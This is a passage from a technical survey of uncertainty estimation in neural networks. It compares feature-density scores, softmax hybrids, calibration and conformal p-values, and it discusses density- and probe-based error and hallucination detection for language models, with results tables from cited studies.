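*Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks through Statistical Inference on Latent Space* (Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2023) instead fits the density model only to training examples that the network classifies correctly, with one Gaussian per class at each hidden layer. For a new input, the method computes the log density under the predicted class's Gaussian at each layer and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Two percentiles of the log densities of the correctly classified examples set the scale, with 0 below the lower percentile and 1 above the upper.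 The method multiplies the numbers from all the layers and accepts the prediction if the product exceeds 0.5. Two layers with values of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.48, so the method rejects the prediction even though both values exceed 0.5.

They trained networks on MNIST with one digit left out, repeating the experiment for each digit. They compared their method with 100 runs of a network with units randomly switched off, and with an ensemble of ten networks. Those two methods accepted a prediction only if at least 99% of the runs or networks agreed. The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

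| Method | Right predictions accepted | Errors rejected | Missing digit rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, lenient percentiles | 93.3% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| Density, middle percentiles | 87.7% | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Density, strict percentiles | 75.3% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Random units switched off | 90.2% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Ensemble | 96.9% | 59.4% | 43.1% |

These methods accept different shares of the correct predictions, so the other two columns aren't directly comparable. Interpolating between the lenient and middle settings suggests that, if the density method accepted 90.2% of correct predictions, it would reject about 81% of errors and 82% of images of the missing digit. That is no more of the ordinary errors than switching off random units rejects, but about 15 percentage points more of the missing-digit images. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli didn't test Gaussians fitted to all the training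 examples, so it's unknown how much leaving out the misclassified ones helps. They also warn that multiplying the layers' values treats the layers as independent, which is a strong assumption in a deep network.

### Predicting the loss

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, also train a second model on the first one's errors, but they use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The second model predicts the expected loss $R(x)$ at an input. They then subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty $A(x)$, which is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have:

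$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}(x)=R(x)-A(x).$$

Suppose people label a digit "4" half the time and "9" the other half, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed label. A network that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69, the lowest possible, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero. A network that gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "9" a probability of 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.20. Its epistemic uncertainty is the excess over the minimum, 0.51.

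The second model can take feature density as an input, along with the variance of the first model's predictions. Lahlou and colleagues add these inputs because they are mainly interested in systems that keep collecting data. The first model's error at a point usually falls once that point joins the training set, so the second model needs information about which regions the current training data cover.

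A Gaussian process fitted to a curve illustrates why variance alone isn't enough. The data had a gap in the middle, where the true curve lay well outside the process's predicted range. Adding five points reduced the estimated uncertainty to almost zero everywhere, even though the first fit had been badly wrong in the gap. DEUP learned from the first fit's errors that the process's variances were too small, and gave larger uncertainties.

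The subtraction makes sense for choosing which examples to label next, but not for deciding whether to trust a prediction. The network that gives "4" and "9" equal probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty about the ambiguous digit, but its prediction is still wrong half the time. A confidence score should therefore use the predicted loss $R(x)$ before the subtraction.

### Keeping softmax in charge

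A fixed formula can combine the scores without training a second model. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) start from the observation that a system that only accepts or rejects predictions doesn't need to distinguish between misclassified familiar inputs and inputs from new classes, because it should reject both. Separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, as DDU does, is still useful if they call for different responses, such as getting a second opinion on ambiguous inputs and checking the camera when inputs are unfamiliar.

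Their method, SIRC, combines a softmax score $S_1$, which has a maximum value $S_1^{\max}$, with another score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs:

$$C=-(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\bigl(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\bigr).$$

They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on familiar data, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation. The exponential is then close to zero for most familiar inputs, so the ranking is almost the same as with softmax alone. The table gives the combined score when $S_1$ is the softmax confidence.

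| Softmax confidence | Second score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | at the mean | −0.105 |
| 0.5 | at the mean | −0.525 |
| 0.9 | 6 standard deviations below | −2.11 |
| 0.9999 | 6 standard deviations below | −0.002 |

In the third row, the very low second score pushes a fairly confident prediction to the bottom of the ranking. In the last row, it makes almost no difference, because the formula multiplies it by the gap between the softmax confidence and 1, which is tiny there. SIRC can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs that the network labels with extreme confidence, which DDU's first step is meant to catch.

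Xia and Bouganis tested two options for the second score. One is the size of the feature vector, and the other is the length of the residual, as in PRISM, with its sign reversed. Neither is a density, but a log density could replace them if it has the properties SIRC assumes.

The networks were ResNet-50s trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows what each score accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions. The new-class figures are averages over nine datasets. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

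| Score | Errors on familiar images accepted | New-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Residual | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM (energy and residual) | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC (softmax confidence and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |

Energy is better than softmax at rejecting new classes but worse at rejecting errors. The network misclassifies about 190 of every 1,000 familiar images, and energy accepts about 34 more of these errors than softmax does. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, energy is the better choice only when there are more than about 420 new-class images for every 1,000 familiar ones. SIRC rejects as many errors as softmax and about as many new-class images as energy.

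However, SIRC's average gain comes mostly from easy cases. Random noise and textures account for about 7 points of its 8.3-point improvement over softmax. For new classes that resemble the known ones, SIRC accepts 60.0% of images, compared with 59.7% for softmax.

### Setting the temperature from density

Combining the scores can also make probabilities better calibrated. *Density-aware calibration*, introduced by Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, divides the logits by a temperature that differs from one input to another:

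$$T(x)=w_0+\sum_\ell w_\ell\,r_\ell(x).$$

Here $r_\ell(x)$ is the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training example at layer $\ell$, after normalising the features. The method learns the weights from held-out familiar images by minimising the squared error of the class probabilities. The weights on the distances can't be negative, so a more distant input never gets a lower temperature. The predicted label stays the same, and a standard calibration method can then adjust the probabilities further.

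For the digit with logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros, a temperature of 1 gives "4" a probability of 0.84. If the same logits came from an input far from the training data and the temperature rose to 2, the probability would fall to 0.49.

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on clean images and on images with 18 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs. The table gives its average expected calibration error with and without the density-based step.

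| Known data and network | Temperature scaling | With density |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.042 | 0.038 |

The reduction in error ranges from nearly half to none. The vision transformer's error was 0.038 before any calibration, so the density-based step only reversed the increase caused by temperature scaling. With another calibration method, the error of a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.110 to 0.150, although Tomani and colleagues describe the gains as consistent.

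Adding density to temperature scaling had a small effect on ranking. On the ImageNet DenseNet-169, it raised the OOD AUROC for household objects in new classes from 0.849 to 0.855.

If the features have length 1, they are at most 2 apart, so the temperature has an upper limit. Like a fixed temperature, it therefore can't remove the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

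Density-aware calibration learns from familiar images how strongly distance from the training data should lower confidence, then applies the same linear rule to unfamiliar images. Familiar images show how errors increase towards the edge of the data, but errors may follow a different pattern beyond it.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal p-values

A log density of −300 means little on its own. A *conformal p-value* compares it with the densities of held-out familiar inputs. With $n$ held-out inputs,

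$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out inputs with density no higher than the new one}}{n+1}.$$

If 20 of 999 held-out inputs have a density no higher than the new input's, then $p=21/1000=0.021$. The held-out inputs must not have been used to train the network or fit the density, or their densities would tend to be too high.

The guarantee requires the new input to be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all 1,000 are independent draws from the same distribution. The new input is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it is among the 21 lowest is at most 21 in 1,000, so flagging inputs with $p\le0.021$ gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2.1%, even if the density model is poor.

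The 2.1% is an average over possible held-out sets, so a particular set may give a higher or lower rate. With 999 held-out inputs and a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed a stronger version whose guarantee holds for the particular data used. They also derived a bound on the false-alarm rate that covers all thresholds at once, so a user can choose the threshold after looking at the scores.

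Someone who screens many inputs may care more about the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar. A threshold of 0.05 flags about 50 familiar inputs, so even if it also catches all ten unfamiliar ones, five in six flags are false alarms. The average of this share is called the *false discovery rate*. It is harder to control here because the p-values all depend on the same held-out set, and therefore on one another. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive and that exact control is still possible, again as an average over held-out sets.

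Valid p-values don't guarantee that the flags catch errors. If we replaced the density with a random number, the p-values would still be valid, but a threshold of 0.05 would flag only about 5% of errors. Validity also isn't guaranteed for familiar patients scanned on a new machine, because their scans aren't exchangeable with the held-out ones.

The same calculation works for a combined score such as SIRC. If the held-out set contains only inputs that the network classified correctly, the threshold limits the share of correct predictions that the system rejects. Limiting the error rate among accepted predictions requires labelled examples from the conditions in which the system will be used.

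### The objection that hybrids inherit both parts' faults

Li and colleagues argue that combining features with logits doesn't solve the basic problems of either. They tested a simple hybrid that adds the normalised Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence. It improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage over the two separate scores on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat those scores either.

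This objection is strong for OOD detection. Feature collapse makes both the density score and softmax less reliable, because the network computes the logits from the same features. Softmax also gives low confidence to familiar images with more than one reasonable label, so adding it to a density score can make those images look unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues used softmax and similar scores to distinguish such images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

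That last fault is largely an advantage for failure detection, since a network is more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous image. Li and colleagues measured only OOD detection in their experiments on hybrids, so their results don't test this use. Ramalho and Miranda's results support combining the scores to find errors, as does Shin and Kim's 2026 finding that feature distances helped only when added to softmax.

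How the scores are combined also determines which of their mistakes remain. DDU withholds a prediction if either score is bad, so it misses only the errors that both scores miss, but it raises the false alarms of both. If the density threshold rejects 5% of correct predictions and the entropy threshold rejects a different 5%, the system rejects 10% of them. A fair comparison would let softmax alone reject 10% of correct predictions too. Softmax may then catch more errors under mild covariate shift, where density flags many inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

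## Density scores for language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and adds one token to the text, so each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. But the user wants one confidence score for the whole answer, and an answer can be false even if every token plausibly follows the text before it.

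### Features, pooling and a reference set

Every layer computes a feature vector, called a *hidden state*, for every token. A model with 32 layers computes 640 hidden states for a 20-token answer, not counting those for the question.

There are two simple ways to turn one layer's vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$ into a single score. One averages the vectors and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average $\bar h$. The other computes a distance for each token and averages the distances. Under the same Gaussian, the results differ by the spread of the tokens within the answer:

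$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T} D^2(h_i)=D^2(\bar h)+\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(h_i-\bar h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\bar h).$$

Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer has two tokens, at 3 and −3. The average of the token vectors is 0, so its distance from the mean is 0, while the average of the tokens' squared distances is 9. Averaging the distances avoids this cancellation but still dilutes an error confined to one token. If a wrong name in a 20-token answer raises one token's squared distance by 500, the answer's score rises by only 25.

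Free text also has no short list of classes to fit Gaussians to. The simplest option is to fit one Gaussian to all the features. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, instead treat the next token as the class, which lets them adapt out-of-distribution scores from image classification. They report strong accuracy at detecting false output in reasoning tasks, using detectors that need no training and only one answer per question.

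It's also unclear what counts as in-distribution. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that the pre-training data of a general-purpose model are enormous and usually not public. Even if the data were available, a density fitted to all of them would include subjects on which the model performs badly.

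Researchers therefore fit the density to a smaller reference set, and the score measures resemblance to that set. A medical question is far from a reference set of news articles, even though the model may have trained on thousands of medical pages. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) uses a different reference for each question, comparing the hidden states of the answer with those of the documents the system retrieved for that question.

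### Summaries and translations

The reference set is easier to choose for a model with one narrow task. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned the PEGASUS model to summarise BBC articles and trained another model to translate English into French. Both have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. The researchers averaged the last-layer hidden states of each part to get one vector for the input and one for the output.

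They extended the Relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance under a broad background Gaussian, to both vectors. For summaries, they fitted the main Gaussians to 10,000 BBC articles and their reference summaries. They fitted the background Gaussians to general web pages and the model's own summaries of them. A positive score means the text looks more like the web pages than the BBC data.

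They compared these scores with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the output is under the model, per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y_{<t}$ is the output before token $t$. If every token has a probability of 0.9, perplexity is 1.11 at any length, but the probability of the whole sequence falls from 0.59 with five tokens to 0.12 with 20. The table gives the OOD AUROC for the summarisation model.

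| OOD data | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, output | Relative, output | Relative, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Perplexity was lower on average for the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles than for the familiar BBC articles, so it ranked the two datasets in the wrong order. One possible reason is that the model often failed on CNN articles by producing the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be very probable whatever the article is about.

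In translation, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 on every OOD dataset. Relative Mahalanobis on the input ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, except on legal texts, where it scored 0.389. Legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why no score detected them reliably.

Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict output quality. They used human ratings from 1 to 5 for summaries and the automatic metric BLEURT for translations. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for no relation. The sign of each score is reversed where needed so that a higher $\tau$ is better.

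| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all data | Translations, in-distribution only | Translations, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Among summaries of BBC articles, the distances had almost no relation to quality. They became useful when the test included other sources, on which the model tends to do worse, so much of their correlation with quality probably comes from differences between the sources. Perplexity instead did poorly outside the BBC articles, and its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.068 on the casual dialogues alone.

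The combined score in the last row adds the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance. For example, an output at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 20th for distance gets 110. The system abstains on the outputs with the highest sums. At almost every abstention rate, the remaining outputs were better than those left by either score alone. With the combined score, the system withheld summaries of dialogues and Reddit stories first, and kept nearly all those of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it had rejected about 30% of the total.

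For translation, perplexity alone was better than distance alone until the system abstained on more than about 65% of inputs, after which distance was better.

### Distances for each token, with a regression on top

General-purpose chat models have no single domain like BBC news. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 11 datasets of summaries and questions. Mahalanobis scores computed from one averaged vector per answer did about as well as random rejection or worse on nearly all of them. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores did better than random rejection but didn't beat the probability of the answer.

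Their own method has five steps:

1. Generate answers to training questions and grade them, by comparing them with reference answers or with an automatic metric.
2. At each layer, fit a Gaussian to the hidden states of tokens from good answers only.
3. For other graded answers, compute each token's distance at every layer and average over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. Reduce these numbers to ten and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality from them. The probability of the answer can serve as an extra input.
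5. Refit the Gaussians to all the training data, again using only good answers.

Averaging token distances worked better than averaging vectors on nearly every dataset, and middle layers usually worked better than the last. Fitting the Gaussians only to good answers raised the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for rejecting the worst answers first, by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

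The next table gives this ratio for Llama on six of the datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and CoQA and SciQ test reading comprehension. TriviaQA has questions with short factual answers, and MMLU is multiple choice. Semantic entropy and SAR compare five sampled answers. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is true.

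| Score | TruthfulQA | CoQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8k | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.171 | 0.416 | 0.466 | 0.669 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
| SAR | 0.105 | 0.465 | 0.440 | 0.710 | 0.455 | 0.284 |
| SAPLMA | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| Regression on relative distances | 0.251 | 0.324 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
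| The same, with probability added | 0.353 | 0.419 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

The distances alone did worse than the answer's probability on four of these six datasets, even with a regression trained on graded answers. Combining the two gave the best result in the table on TruthfulQA, GSM8k and MMLU. On TriviaQA, adding the distances to the probability improved the result by only 0.015. The combined method increases running time by 5% to 8%, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers.

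Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained the regression on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one. They compared it with a hybrid rule that then combines the regression's output with the answer's probability.

| Test data | Probability alone | Regression, seen | Regression, unseen | Hybrid, seen | Hybrid, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
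| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

On unseen medical questions and TruthfulQA, the regression scored lower than the plain probability. The hybrid did better, but its scores on those two datasets were within 0.01 of the probability alone, so the distances added almost nothing there. They helped on unseen SciQ and MMLU questions. SAPLMA's score dropped more, from 0.388 to 0.091 on SciQ.

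### How correctness labels enter

This method is only partly a density score because it uses graded answers twice, first to choose the data for the Gaussians and then to train the regression. A *probe* such as SAPLMA learns directly from labelled errors, without estimating density. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) describes the simplest kind of probe as a weighted sum of the features, trained to be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones.

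| Method | Uses hidden states | Uses right and wrong labels | Samples several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to all answers | yes | no | no |
| Gaussian fitted to good answers | yes | to select answers | no |
| Regression on distances | yes | yes | no |
| Probe for correctness | yes | yes | no |
| Semantic entropy | no | no | yes |
| Semantic entropy probe | yes | no | only in training |

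*Semantic entropy* groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. If seven of ten answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the entropy from the counts is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) includes, for comparison, a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. The probe therefore learns from agreement among sampled answers instead of their correctness.

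The choice of reference answers, the ones the Gaussian describes, also matters. The earlier one-feature example had two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 2 apart. Suppose that one now represents right answers, with a mean of −1, and the other wrong answers, with a mean of 1. The confidence score is the negative distance from the mean of the reference answers.

| Reference answers | Their mean | Failure AUROC |
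|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | −1 | 0.86 |
| 90% right | −0.8 | 0.81 |
| 50% right | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% right | 0.8 | 0.19 |

A classifier trained on the labels could still reach the best possible value, 0.92. Without labels, the density score works here only if most reference answers are right. If most are wrong, the right answers are the unusual ones, and the score ranks them lowest.

### Recent comparisons

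In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. These models are small and several years old because one of the datasets has human labels only for answers from a fixed set of models. The researchers fitted densities to averaged hidden states without using correctness labels, and they didn't test probes trained on errors.

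The four tasks were answering from supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to answer questions about things that don't exist. The table gives the failure AUROC, averaged over the three models. Answer agreement is a score called DegMat, which measures how far ten sampled answers imply one another.

| Score | Supplied documents | Short facts | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
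|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Answer agreement | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Mahalanobis and Relative Mahalanobis were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that this is because a false answer comes from the same model as a true one, so its hidden states need not be unusual.

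That would explain values near 0.5, but not values as low as 0.27. The models were wrong more often than right on every task, so the reference answers may have been mostly wrong too, as in the last row of the one-feature example. This can't be the whole explanation, because at least 86% of the short factual answers were wrong, yet the AUROC for them was about 0.5.

Answer length may also contribute. Averaging more token vectors tends to bring the average closer to the overall mean, so long answers can look familiar. Long answers were also wrong more often on the task with supplied documents. For the larger Llama model, the error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth.

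The density estimates themselves were probably poor as well. Each task had 1,000 training examples, while the smaller Llama model has 4,096 features per token, so the plain covariance matrix of those features cannot be inverted without some correction. Consistent with this, a hybrid score that averaged the percentile ranks of perplexity and Mahalanobis distance within the training data had the same AUROCs as perplexity alone, to two decimals. This would happen if almost every test answer lay farther out than all the training answers, because the distance would then add the same rank to each. But estimation error is unlikely to be the only problem, since the robust score in the last row, which reduces the number of dimensions before estimating the covariance, did only slightly better.

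Trained probes also have trouble on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that all the detectors it analysed performed close to random on data unlike their training data. It also attributed much of their success on RAGTruth, the dataset Agnimo and colleagues used for supplied documents, to a spurious correlation.

Even when a probe works, its features may add little to what the output already provides. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, predicted errors made by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about computer security. They first used the question, the text of the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples, then added a probe on the hidden states.

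On a task that required recalling catalogue identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, the probe raised the AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, because the identifiers alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response. A density fitted without labels would probably add less than these probes did, since the fit doesn't use any information about which directions in the hidden states go with errors.

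### A fluent false answer to an ordinary question

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The question is common, the answer is fluent, and "Sydney" and "Australia" appear together in many documents. The four premises behind density scores hold to different degrees in this case.

*The features keep the needed information.* This may well be true, as the probes that Li, Ma and Wang trained found some information about correctness that the output didn't provide. But the premise is only that the features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and here none of the inputs are unfamiliar.

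A reference set of a few thousand answers is probably too small to estimate a density over thousands of features. A better estimate might not help, though, because "Sydney" is a typical answer to a question about Australian cities even when it is wrong.

*Low density marks unfamiliar inputs.* This can hold perfectly in the example. The density is high, and the question and answer are indeed familiar.

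A density score measures how familiar an input is, so it need not be low when a language model's error comes from a false association between familiar things. Such errors break the assumption that the inputs a network gets wrong are the unfamiliar ones. Fitting the density only to correct answers helps if false answers occupy a different region of the feature space, but the improvement then comes from the correctness labels.

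Other scores can miss the same error. If the model strongly associates Sydney with "capital", it gives the wrong answer a high probability. Agreement among samples fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, a case that *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A correctness probe might catch the error, but only if the pattern it learned from other questions applies to this one.

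Checking an answer against a source is a more direct way to detect errors. In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, a separate model that compared short factual answers with the relevant Wikipedia page had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the best score that didn't use a reference. This method requires finding the right page first.
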